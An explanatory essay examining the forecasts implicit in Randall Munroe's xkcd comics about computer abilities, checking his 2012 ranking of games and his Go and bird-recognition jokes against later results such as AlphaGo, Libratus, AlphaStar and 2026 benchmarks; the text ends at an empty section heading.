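# Randall Munroe's xkcd comics on what computers can and cannot do

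## Three comics about what computers can do

xkcd is a webcomic that the American cartoonist Randall Munroe has published since 2005. Most strips show stick figures talking about science, mathematics, programming or everyday life, and a new one appears three times a week. Between 2012 and 2014 Munroe drew three strips about the abilities of computers: "Game AIs" (#1002), "Reassuring" (#1263) and "Tasks" (#1425). All three are jokes. Each also rests on assumptions about what machines could do at the time and what they would or would not do later, and readers have been checking those assumptions against events ever since.

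Munroe had some practical experience of the subject. He studied physics, with a minor in mathematics and computer science, as he recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* in 2019, and his first job after college was on robots at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. AIPT (2019), an entertainment site covering his talk at that year's New York Comic Con, reported that he designed demonstrations for sensors that might one day go on planetary rovers. His robot explored the floor around the lab and was meant to avoid obstacles. It was strong enough to tow him, so he rode it around the building past puzzled colleagues. NASA did not renew his contract in 2006, and he has drawn comics for a living since. His 2013 speaker biography for Øredev, a software conference, lists training computers to beat humans at rock-paper-scissors among his pastimes.

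"Game AIs", published on 11 January 2012, is a chart titled *Difficulty of Various Games for Computers*. In it, Munroe ranked 20 games, from those that computers play perfectly to those at which they may never outplay people. In "Reassuring", published on 11 September 2013, two characters agree that computers will beat humans at the board game Go "pretty soon", and one then looks for comfort in something humans still do better, according to the transcript in *1263* on Explain xkcd, a fan-written wiki. In "Tasks", published on 24 September 2014, a programmer estimates that it will take a few hours to make an app check whether a user is in a national park, but "a research team and five years" to make it check whether a photo shows a bird, according to the official xkcd transcript. Programmers still use "Tasks" as a yardstick. Willison (2024) marked its tenth anniversary in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks)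 turns ten years old today* by listing the tools that now do the bird check.

These strips contain implicit forecasts, which are claims about what machines will or will not do that a joke takes for granted without stating. They are not predictions in the usual sense, because Munroe gave no probabilities and, apart from the programmer's five years, no deadlines.

### Robots that get stuck against walls

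Later in 2012 Munroe began "What If?", a column in which, according to Science Friday, he answers readers' odd hypothetical questions with mathematics and science. One reader asked how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. In *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe first listed his experience, which included an undergraduate project on robot navigation, school robotics competitions and home-made underwater vehicles. He concluded from this that "Robots never, ever work right." He predicted that the uprising would end quickly because the robots would break down or get stuck against walls.

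In the essay, laboratory robots would charge at the door and fall over. Those that got it open would struggle with the rubber threshold, and most of the rest would end up in a bathroom attacking a paper towel dispenser that they had mistaken for a person. Parked cars could not find anyone to run over, since most had no way to tell where they were going without a driver. Factory robots are powerful, but they cannot leave the factory. Nearly every failure is a failure to see or move. Munroe worried much more about the computers that pass information to the people in charge of nuclear weapons, because those computers could lie to them without having to move.

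Munroe wrote that technology was constantly improving, but that he would assume no advances and consider only machines that already existed. The essay is therefore good evidence of how he saw robots in 2012, but not of what he expected from them ten years later.

An older strip, "Researcher Translation" (#678), from December 2009, is a table that translates researchers' estimates of when consumers will be able to buy a new technology. Explain xkcd's *678* gives the full text. "Five years" means that the researcher has solved the interesting problems and assumes that the business side will be easy. "Ten years" means that nobody has finished inventing the technology, and "25+ years" means that nobody has conclusively proved it impossible. The hover text in xkcd's *Researcher Translation*, which appears when a reader rests the cursor on the image, adds that a technology 20 years away "will be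 20 years away indefinitely".

Fans connect this table with the five years in "Tasks", and Explain xkcd's *1425* cites the table as a reason to think the programmer is too optimistic. The connection is looser than it looks, because the two estimates cover different work. The table gives five years as the time needed to turn finished research into a product, while the programmer in "Tasks" wants five years for the research itself. By the older strip's logic, her project belongs in the ten-year row. Still, readers of #678 had reason to take "five years" as a polite way of saying that nobody knew.

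### Moravec's paradox

The pattern in the robot essay is known as Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for computers, and the reverse. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

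Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, explained it by comparing the human mind to a deep, turbulent pool and calculation to little ripples on its surface. The ripples can form only when the water is still, which people achieve imperfectly by concentrating hard. A calculating machine is like a shallow pan, with no depths to disturb the ripples, and even the beads of an abacus hold numbers better than human memory does.

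A person with a pencil takes several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, with a fair chance of error, while a pocket calculator does it at once. Most adults walk through a doorway without thinking about it because they have had, as Munroe put it in the essay, a lifetime of practice at not falling over. His imaginary robots fail at the same task. The two requests in "Tasks" differ in the same way, since comparing a phone's coordinates with a park boundary is calculation and recognizing a bird is perception.

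The paradox describes a tendency, and it has exceptions on both sides. According to Explain xkcd, a character in "AI", a strip from before the 2012 chart, sums up the field by saying that computers had become good at chess and at driving cars through a desert but could not hold a conversation for five minutes. Chess fits the paradox. Desert driving is an exception because it requires seeing and steering, yet computers could already do it, at least where there was little traffic. Go is the opposite exception. Its rules are short and exact and the whole game is visible on the board, so it should have been easy for computers, yet in 2012 the best human players still beat every program. The reason lies in how programs choose moves.

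### Search, solved games and neural networks

Most game programs of the time relied on tree search. Such a program tries each legal move, then each reply to it, and so on, and works backwards from the results to find the move that leaves it best off against good play. With *b* legal moves at each turn, looking *d* turns ahead means examining about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences of moves. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so three moves by each side produce 35<sup>6</sup>, or roughly 1.8 billion, sequences. Go offers many more moves per turn, so computers have no easy way to search it exhaustively, as Explain xkcd notes.

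Munroe had run into the same problem when drawing an earlier strip, a one-page map of perfect play at tic-tac-toe. In April 2012, three months after "Game AIs", he discussed the strip in an interview published as Math Horizons' *Randall Munroe* (2012). He had worked out that the full tree of possible moves would need a sheet of paper bigger than his dining table. So he drew only a fifth or a sixth of the map by hand, which took about 12 hours, and made the rest by mirroring and flipping that part on a computer. While making the strip, he gave up a belief he had held since school, that the centre is the best opening move. The game is a draw from any opening square if both sides then play optimally.

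Tic-tac-toe is a solved game, and a game can be solved strongly or weakly. It is strongly solved when perfect play is known from every legal position, including those that only a blunder could produce. It is weakly solved when perfect play is known only from the starting position. A program that follows a weak solution from the first move will always get the best result it can force, but it may have no answer if it joins a game already in progress. Munroe's chart has separate bands for the two kinds of solution. His tic-tac-toe map is closer to a weak solution, since it gives one move for each turn and leaves out the positions a reader would reach by playing a different one.

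Photographs need a different method, because a picture of a bird has no list of legal moves. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts example by example until the outputs are right. A convolutional neural network is designed for grid-like data such as photographs. It applies small pattern detectors across the whole grid, so it can find an edge or a patch of colour anywhere. Each further layer combines the previous layer's patterns into larger ones, such as a beak or a wing. Explain xkcd lists these networks among the best methods available when "Tasks" appeared, alongside older systems that relied on hand-designed image features. A Go board is also a grid, and the strongest Go programs later used the same kind of network.

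### Four kinds of claim

The three comics make different kinds of claims, so checking them all the same way can easily be unfair to Munroe or too generous to him.

Some of the comics' claims are about the state of the art at the time. Munroe placed chess among the games at which computers can beat top humans, and readers can check this against match results up to 11 January 2012. Later progress doesn't affect whether the claim was true. The main difficulty is deciding what "beat" means. A single win is weaker evidence than superhuman play, in which a program is reliably better than the best human players under agreed match conditions.

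A ranking orders games by difficulty and needs no dates, so the natural check is to take the games in pairs and see whether the one Munroe ranked as easier fell to computers first. Four games make six pairs. A ranking can pass this check even if every game fell decades sooner than anyone expected. But the order also depends on how much effort people put into each game. An easy game that no laboratory cares about may fall later than a hard one with a famous champion and a well-funded attempt to win. Munroe acknowledged the role of effort on the chart, where he wrote that "focused R&D could change this" beside the games that computers were still losing.

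A claim about timing needs a date and an agreed event. In "Tasks", the programmer asks for a research team and five years. Counting from the comic's publication, that gives a precise enough date of 24 September 2019, though the five years presumably start when she gets the team. The event is vaguer, because a program that recognizes most birds in clear photographs might satisfy one customer and not another. "Reassuring" has a clear enough event but gives no date, only "pretty soon".

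One good counterexample can refute the claim that computers will never do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Munroe wrote that computers "may" never outplay humans at certain games, so strictly speaking, even a counterexample wouldn't make him wrong about what seemed possible in 2012. In TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022), a podcast interview, Munroe explained that a machine with a small set of basic operations can solve any problem that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A smartphone made of vacuum tubes would work in principle, though it would cover a couple of city blocks and melt its way into the ground. If this is right, the limits of current hardware alone are not enough to justify saying "never". The obstacle may be that the computation would take too long or that nobody knows what program to write, and research can change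 both. The obstacle may also be the task itself. Nobody can be good at a game of pure chance, so failing to outplay people at one is not evidence of a limit on computers.

Munroe drew a related distinction in the same interview between questions people can settle by trying something out and arguments over definitions, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Several of the vaguer claims in the comics can shift from one kind to the other. People can check whether a program has beaten the Go champion, but whether it "understands" a sonnet, a word used at the end of "Reassuring", depends on what the speaker counts as understanding.

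### Why a joke is not a probability

Researchers who grade forecasters usually ask for a probability, a defined event and a deadline. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The phrase "may never" can't be scored this way because it doesn't specify a probability. A forecaster could use it to mean that success is very unlikely or only that failure is possible.

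The comic form also makes it harder to be precise. Munroe told the physicist Sean Carroll on Carroll's podcast in 2022 that he has "an instinct to hedge" when he answers "What If?" questions, and that he tries to tell readers when he is unsure. A comic has less room for qualifications, because he writes the words by hand, which he said keeps the count down, and because he has to justify raising the subject with a good punchline or something interesting enough not to need one. In "Reassuring" and "Tasks", characters also make the claims, and a programmer who says "five years" to a client may be bargaining or trying to make the request go away.

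The comics still have some value as evidence. In Harvard Gazette's *Randall Munroe and the power of 'What If?'* (2022), Munroe remarked that the equations are the same whether the subject is deadly serious or ridiculous. He also told Carroll that many of his large charts began as notes to himself, made while he was trying to understand something. "Game AIs" looks like one of those charts with jokes added at the hard end, so its middle rows should be read more strictly than its last ones. Munroe is unlikely to say how the chart should be read. He has spent little time on the fan wiki, and a journalist quoted in Explain xkcd's *Randall Munroe* attributes this to his belief in "the death of the author", the view that a writer's intentions do not settle what a work means.

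The audience for "Tasks" is also evidence of what many programmers believed in September 2014, because the joke works only on readers who already find it plausible that recognizing a bird is a research project.

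## The 2012 ranking of games, and how each game turned out

The 20 games in "Game AIs" fall into five bands. According to xkcd's official transcript, the games within each band also go from easier to harder. Munroe put dates beside only four games: ghost, Connect Four, checkers and chess.

| Band in the comic | Games, from easier to harder |
|---|---|
| Solved for all possible positions | Tic-tac-toe, nim, ghost, Connect Four |
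| Solved for starting positions | Gomoku, checkers |
| Computers can beat top humans | Scrabble, Counter-Strike, beer pong, Reversi, chess, Jeopardy |
| Computers still lose to top humans | StarCraft, poker, Arimaa, Go |
| Computers might never do better than people | Snakes and Ladders, Mao, Seven Minutes in Heaven, Calvinball |

### The solved games

Munroe listed Connect Four among the strongly solved games and correctly dated it to 1995. That year, John Tromp compiled a database of every position that can arise after four moves by each side, which extended perfect play to the whole game. James Allen and Victor Allis had each shown in October 1988 that the first player can force a win, but theirs were weak solutions.

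Checkers is in the right place too. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta announced in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw, and *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) uses checkers as its example of a weakly solved game. Ghost, in which players take turns adding letters and try not to complete a word, is less clear. Munroe published a perfect strategy for it on his blog, but Explain xkcd's *Game AIs* notes that the dictionary used determines which player wins.

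A program that plays perfectly isn't always good at beating people. The Nine Men's Morris paper describes programs whose only information about each position is whether it is a win, a draw or a loss. Such a program treats all draws alike, so it may choose one that its opponent can easily hold over one where a single mistake by the opponent would lose the game. It can't lose, but it may win less often than a weaker program that sets traps.

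Reversi has moved up since 2012. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computation that Othello, the modern form of Reversi, is a draw with perfect play. The game has about 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions, far too many to store, and the solution does not cover them all. It consists of one optimal game and software that is guaranteed at least a draw against an opponent who departs from that game at any point. This is a weak solution, so Reversi now belongs beside checkers. Munroe's placing was correct when he drew it, because the program Logistello had beaten the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997, but nobody had solved the full-size game.

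### What "can beat top humans" meant in 2012

Munroe gave two dates for chess. The first is 10 February 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the opening game of a match. Kasparov won the match 4–2 but lost a rematch in May 1997. The second is 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz at a team event between people and machines. Explain xkcd calls this the last human win against a top computer. A year later Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game. Ponomariov's win still appears to be the last under tournament conditions without a handicap.

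Giving both dates shows how long the two sides were close. Choosing a single date of "victory" within that decade would be partly arbitrary, and the same problem comes up with poker and StarCraft.

Jeopardy is at the bottom of its band, but the evidence for its placement is much thinner. IBM's Watson beat the quiz show's champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in a televised exhibition in February 2011, eleven months before the comic. Watson won by a large margin, but there was only one match, and Watson received the clues as electronic text and pressed its buzzer very quickly. In the comic's hover text, Munroe jokes that Jennings is the human champion at Seven Minutes in Heaven.

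The placing of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, is doubtful. Explain xkcd defends it by arguing that a computer would have essentially perfect aim and reflexes, as the tools players use to cheat already show. But it also says that an average player can beat the computer-controlled enemies in one official version of the game. Nobody seems to have staged a match between a team of programs and a top professional team with agreed limits on reaction time. Without such limits, a win would mostly show that computers point and click faster than people. The placing of beer pong rests on a video of a University of Illinois robot making accurate throws, rather than on a match against a champion.

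### The four games that computers were still losing

Omar Syed invented Arimaa in response to Deep Blue. He wanted a game that could be played with a chess set, that his four-year-old son could learn, and that would be harder for computers than chess. A player may take up to four steps in a turn, so a typical position allows around 17,000 turns, compared with about 35 moves in chess. Syed offered a prize for any program running on ordinary hardware that could beat three strong human players. David Wu's program Sharp won it on 18 April 2015, taking seven of nine games.

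Go was next, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Poker is harder to date because it is a family of games. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly won a two-player limit match against professionals in July 2008, more than three years before the comic. In 2015 the university's Cepheus played two-player limit so close to perfectly that the researchers called the game essentially solved. Munroe's ranking of poker was therefore out of date for two-player limit, the simplest serious form of the game, but right for the forms that most people play.

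Computers are usually said to have overtaken the best human poker players in January 2017. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals for 20 days and 120,000 hands, and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. In 2019 Pluribus, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em over 10,000 hands, so Explain xkcd is out of date when it says that people remain ahead at tables with more players.

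StarCraft is a war game in which players gather resources, build an army and direct it in real time. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reported that its program had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games used one map and one of the game's three races, Protoss, which was not TLO's usual race. AlphaStar also read the positions of all visible units directly, without moving a camera around the map as people do. According to Scientific American, critics objected that its speed and precision were superhuman. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, but conceded in a clarification that its bursts were sometimes faster than theirs. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a version that had to use the camera and had trained for only seven days.

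DeepMind accepted much of the criticism in its next test. The program described in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an October announcement under the same name, used a camera, played all three races and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played on the public server, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reported that it ranked above 99.8 percent of rated players. That is a very high standard but still short of superhuman, because in a pool of 100,000 players the top 0.2 percent would be 200 people, including the best professionals. The program also played anonymously, so opponents couldn't study it and come back with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how well it would hold up against repeated play, and MaNa remarked that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.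 Anonymous commenters on Explain xkcd report that Joona "Serral" Sotala, one of the world's best players, beat it decisively.

### Comparing the two orders

The chart ranks StarCraft as the easiest of these four games for computers, followed by poker, Arimaa and Go, but computers won at them in almost the opposite order.

| Game | Place in the comic (1 = easiest) | Place in order of machine wins | Result used for the date |
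|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 1 | 4 | AlphaStar above 99.8 percent of rated players, October 2019 |
| Poker | 2 | 3 | Libratus, two-player no-limit, January 2017 |
| Arimaa | 3 | 1 | Sharp, 7–2, April 2015 |
| Go | 4 | 2 | AlphaGo, March 2016 |

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of items, subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order, and divides by the total. A score of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly reversed ones. Only one of the six pairs here, Arimaa before Go, came out as Munroe had it, so

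τ = (1 − 5) / 6 ≈ −0.67.

Munroe's ranking did poorly, but with only four games, this could be chance. Four games can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those are at least this badly reversed, so a random ranking would do at least as poorly one time in six.

The result also depends on what counts as winning at poker. If the 2008 limit match counts, computers won at poker first, three pairs of games match the comic's order and three reverse it, and tau is 0. If only the six-player game counts and AlphaStar's matches of December 2018 are enough for StarCraft, computers won at poker last and tau is about −0.33. None of these choices makes tau positive. The figure based on Libratus stays the same under a stricter standard by which computers haven't yet won at StarCraft, because StarCraft is last either way.

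Some readers objected to the ranking the day the comic was published. In *The spectrum of Human-Computer competition* (2012), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, one commenter argued that poker should be closer to the hard end than Go, because good play depends on working out how opponents think. Another predicted that within ten years at most, nobody would be able to beat online poker bots, and the poker program Libratus appeared five years later.

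### Why hidden information mattered more than a big board

Munroe's order makes sense if difficulty means the number of positions a program has to search, since Go has a huge board and poker has only 52 cards. But programs can reduce a large search tree by looking only at promising moves and estimating who is ahead without playing to the end. In Go and Arimaa, both players see the whole board, so the best move depends only on the current position.

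Poker is an exception to that rule. Suppose there is $100 in the pot on the last round and a player bets another $100, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent must pay $100 to call, and will win $200 if the bet is a bluff. If a fraction *q* of such bets are bluffs, calling earns on average 200*q* − 100(1 − *q*) dollars, which is zero when *q* is one third. An opponent can beat a player who bluffs less often than that by always folding, and one who bluffs more often by always calling. So how a player should play a worthless hand depends on how they would have played a good one. A program can't work this out by searching forward from the cards it holds, because it needs a consistent strategy for all the hands it might have held.

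Hidden information alone doesn't make a game hard for computers. The MetaFilter commenter who wanted poker lower on the chart pointed out that Scrabble players also hide their tiles, yet programs consistently beat champions. Scrabble players gain much less from misleading each other, so a program can do well by finding high-scoring words.

StarCraft adds several other difficulties. Players must send scouts to find out what an opponent is building, and a mistake in the first minutes may not matter until much later. The game runs in real time, so a program can't pause it for a long search, and DeepMind counted roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step. No single strategy is best, because armies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

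This last feature made training difficult. A program that learns by playing against itself may cycle endlessly between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, without improving. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of programs. The main agents trained to beat every opponent, including older versions of themselves, while "exploiters" looked only for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league still needed to start from human games. Imitating those games produced a program better than 84 percent of human players, and 44 days of league training improved it further.

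However, the games are hard to compare because researchers put different amounts of effort into them at different times. One programmer won the Arimaa prize, while AlphaStar took a large team and a lot of specialized hardware. DeepMind began building StarCraft research tools with the game's publisher in 2016, after its work on Go had succeeded, so computers would probably have beaten top players at StarCraft later than at Go even if the two games were equally hard. But other researchers had run StarCraft competitions since about 2009 without producing a program near professional level, which suggests that StarCraft really was difficult.

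### StarCraft since 2019

There seems to have been no formal match since then to settle whether a program can reliably beat the best StarCraft professionals under human-like limits. Recent studies have tested language models instead. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave models one hour to write a program to play the original StarCraft against other programs, not people. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest human-written ones. In *JEV-Star* (2026), GPT-6 planned strategy for a faster control program and twice beat StarCraft II's strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. That is a modest level, since DeepMind's imitation-trained agent was already beating the built-in "Elite" opponent in 95 percent of games in 2019, and DeepMind rated that opponent at about gold, a middling league.

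Generals.io, a simpler online war game in which most of the map is hidden, is a better guide to what training by self-play can now do. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that topped the public ladder in all ten weekly standings during its run. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community regards as the best ever. StarCraft has no comparable record of many games against a named champion who has time to adapt, probably more because there have been few attempts since AlphaStar than because of any barrier in the game.

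### Taking the "never" band apart

Two of the four games in the last band don't test computers. Snakes and Ladders is pure chance. Explain xkcd notes that Munroe's arrow for it points at the line between the last two bands. In Seven Minutes in Heaven, two people go into a closet to do as they like, and nobody wins or loses.

Mao is a competitive card game in which players try to get rid of their cards. New players are not told the rules and must work them out from the penalties they receive. The winner of each round adds a secret rule, so a good player has to both infer rules and invent them. One commenter on Explain xkcd thought inference should be easy for a program, because every penalty is feedback. Another replied that the rules may cover how people sit or what they must say when someone plays a king, so the program would have to watch the whole room.

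No published match appears to pit programs against people at Mao, but several tests come close to measuring one part of the game, which is working out hidden rules. In Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s, one player invents a secret rule about which cards may follow which, and the others try to find it by playing cards. *Can LLMs play the game of science* (Louapre, 2026) turned Eleusis into a single-player test of 15 language models, with 26 rules such as "only red cards" and three rounds for each rule. A model had up to 30 turns, scored more for a quick answer and lost two points for each wrong guess. In the results published by Hugging Face, Gemini 3 Pro led with 17.3 points a round. GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97 percent of rounds but came fifth, because it waited an average of 4.6 turns after it had the right answer. No people took the test, so the scores can't show whether programs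 would beat them.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by hiding the goal as well as the rules. Its 70 small text games have laws such as "lilies grow only on the graves of roses". At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, sometimes after more than an hour. The best model tested on all of them, Claude Opus 5, beat 50. The comparison is generous to humans, since it takes the best result on each game from a group of people who like puzzles, but taking the best model result on each game still gave only 57.

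Battleday and colleagues also gave an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a plain description of the rules, and its wins rose from 18 to 69. *Witness* (2026) ran a similar experiment on eight puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 97.8 with the hidden rules in its instructions, 34.1 points more than with general advice of the same length. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained only one point from the rules and scored 10.1, so it had trouble playing even when it knew them. But Gemini and Opus played well once they had the rules, and most of their failures came from not discovering them. This is close to the difficulty Munroe joked about with Mao.

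That gap may not last. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of grid games without instructions, scored by how many actions a player needs compared with a person. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 40.7 on the 25 public games in the standard set-up, and 99.9 inside a system that builds an explicit model of each game's rules. Scores on unseen games are much lower. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported 16.53 on the hidden set, but the contest allowed only one graphics processor and no access to the leading models, which explains part of the drop. DiG-bench gives clearer evidence that high scores on the public games may not carry over. On its hardest two tiers, an agent that had scored 95.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games did no better than the same model without the extra machinery.

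*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) used a design even closer to Mao, adding hidden rules to the ordinary rules of familiar games. But the models studied records of play rather than playing the games themselves.

Researchers have done less work on inventing rules. The nearest established game is Nomic, which the philosopher Peter Suber designed so that changing the rules is a move. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) recounts Suber's view that writing a program to track a game of Nomic would be as hard as playing it, since someone would have to rewrite the program after every rule change. Language models weaken that objection because they can read a new rule in ordinary English. In *NomicLaw* (2025), groups of models spent five rounds proposing rules for a described dilemma, arguing for them and voting. A winning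 proposal earned 10 points and a tied one earned 5. The game rewards persuading other models, and no people compete in it. Scientific American has published a proposal for a "Gardner test", in which a program learns the rules of a new game, in plain English, only when play begins. That would test quick learning, but the rules would stay fixed during play.

In Calvinball, from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, the players make up rules as they go and may not use the same ones twice. Calvin's babysitter plays very well once she realizes how it works, so the game involves some skill. A program could try to match her, but someone would have to decide who had won, which is difficult when the score can be "Q to 12", as Hobbes has reported.

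## Go and the 2013 comic about reassuring parables

In the 2012 chart, Go was the hardest of the games that Munroe thought computers might still win with more research. He returned to Go twenty months later in "Reassuring". Two of his recurring stick figures, whom fans call Megan and Cueball, are at a computer, and Megan says that computers look likely to beat humans at Go "pretty soon". Cueball calls Go "the last of the big ones". He tries to name something humans still do better, and settles on inventing reassuring parables about things humans are better at. Megan types briefly, then says she has written a Python script that generates thousands of them per second. Its output starts "Computers will never understand a sonnet computers will never enjoy a salad" and breaks off partway through the next word.

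In the hover text, a human reflects that people are at least better at quietly amusing themselves, oblivious to their pending obsolescence, while a nearby Dell Inspiron contentedly displays the bouncing-shape screensaver it has been running for years. The strip implies that computers will soon win at Go and that they can also take over consoling people about it.

### Computer Go in September 2013

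Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), whose group developed the Go program Fuego, explained why the methods that had worked for chess failed in Go. A Go player may have more than 250 legal moves. With 250, three moves by each side produce 250<sup>6</sup>, or about 240 trillion, sequences, compared with a few billion in chess. A chess program can also stop searching partway and judge the position by adding up the value of the pieces. This doesn't work in Go, because the stones are all alike and whether a group of them will survive can depend on the whole board.

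Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers took up around 2006, avoids judging positions. The program follows a promising line of moves to the edge of the tree it has built so far, then plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. It keeps only the result, updates the win count of every position along the line, and adds a new position to the tree. After many repetitions, it might find that random games end in a win 73 percent of the time after one move and 54 percent after another. A move with 7 wins in 10 games is a riskier choice than one with 65,000 wins in 100,000, because ten games are too few to trust. Programs therefore usually play the move with the most wins.

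In August 2009 Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game, but on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. On the full board, programs still needed a handicap, which gives the weaker player extra stones at the start. In March 2013, six months before the comic, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone took a four-stone handicap and beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, at a Tokyo event described in *Notch one more for computers*. Schaeffer and colleagues took a four-stone win over a top professional to mean that the program played about as well as a very strong amateur.

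### "Pretty soon" against the dated forecasts

On the day the strip appeared, Go players on the forum Life in 19x19 wondered what had prompted it. The player emeraldemon, who started the thread *xkcd*, thought that professional-level programs were "probably still between 5 and 50 years away". Mike Novack argued that Monte Carlo tree search was already running into diminishing returns, because its percentages become more reliable only very slowly as the number of random games grows. Novack thought that serious improvement would need a new idea, and that nobody could predict when one would come. An anonymous commenter on Explain xkcd expected "the Deep Blue of Go" within five years.

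In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) noted that the program Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012, a very strong amateur rank, and that programs had been gaining about one dan a year. At that rate, they might beat the world champion "in about a decade". Progress may have been slower than that. Crazy Stone took from January 2012 to March 2014 to rise from 5 to 6 dan on one Go server. Zen beat one leading professional with four handicap stones in 2012 and another with three in March 2016. Two games against different opponents are weak evidence, but at one stone every four years, programs would have needed about twelve more years to play professionals on even terms.

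In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote only that programs would "eventually" match the best players, and acknowledged that progress had slowed. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had predicted this would take at least another ten years. They did not name the experts, and because they led the project that proved the prediction wrong, they had some reason to stress how surprising their success was.

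AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two and a half years after the comic. Megan's "pretty soon" was a better forecast than Bostrom's decade or the forum's 5 to 50 years, though its vagueness helped. The anonymous five-year forecast deserves more credit because it could have been wrong. Novack was too cautious about the date but right that a new idea was needed. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* reports that Go programmers began to consider deep convolutional networks late in 2014. AlphaGo won using these networks, which hardly any Go programmers were using when Munroe drew the comic.

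### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to guide it. The first, the policy network, assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games by human experts until it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time, compared with the previous record of 44 percent. The search uses these probabilities to skip most of the 250 moves.

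A network that copies people is unlikely to surpass them, so DeepMind next had versions of the policy network play thousands of games against each other. The company used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make the network more likely to choose winning moves. Silver and Hassabis reported that the improved network beat the strongest existing Go programs without any search, by playing the moves it rated highest.

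DeepMind also used self-play to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), this network was trained to predict the winners of games that the improved policy network had played. AlphaGo could then judge a position without playing it out to the end, which earlier Go programs could not do well.

During a game, the search has to divide its time between moves that have done well so far and moves it has barely tried. At each position *s* in the tree, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

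*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*,*a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)).

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives this version for AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes nearly the same rule in AlphaGo. *Q* is the move's average result so far, and *P* is its prior probability from the policy network. *N*(*s*) counts the search's visits to the position, and *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often it has tried the move there. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores, and *Learning to Play* (2026) gives it as 5 for AlphaGo.

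Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 60 times, with an average result of 0.55 and a prior of 0.4, and move B only 9 times, with an average of 0.50 and a prior of 0.1. A scores 0.55 + 5 × 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.88. B scores 0.50 + 5 × 0.1 × 10/10, or 1.00, so the search tries B next even though its average is lower. If four more visits to B leave its average unchanged, its score drops to 0.86 and the search goes back to A. A move with a low prior from the policy network can still get many visits, but only if its results are good.

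When the search reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways. The value network estimates who will win, and a smaller, faster network plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo weights the two results equally and uses them to update the average value of each move that led to the position. When time runs out, it plays the move the search has visited most often.

AlphaGo's search was much more selective than Deep Blue's, which examined thousands of times more positions in its chess games. But AlphaGo still needed a lot of hardware. According to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, the version that ran across many machines used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

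### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

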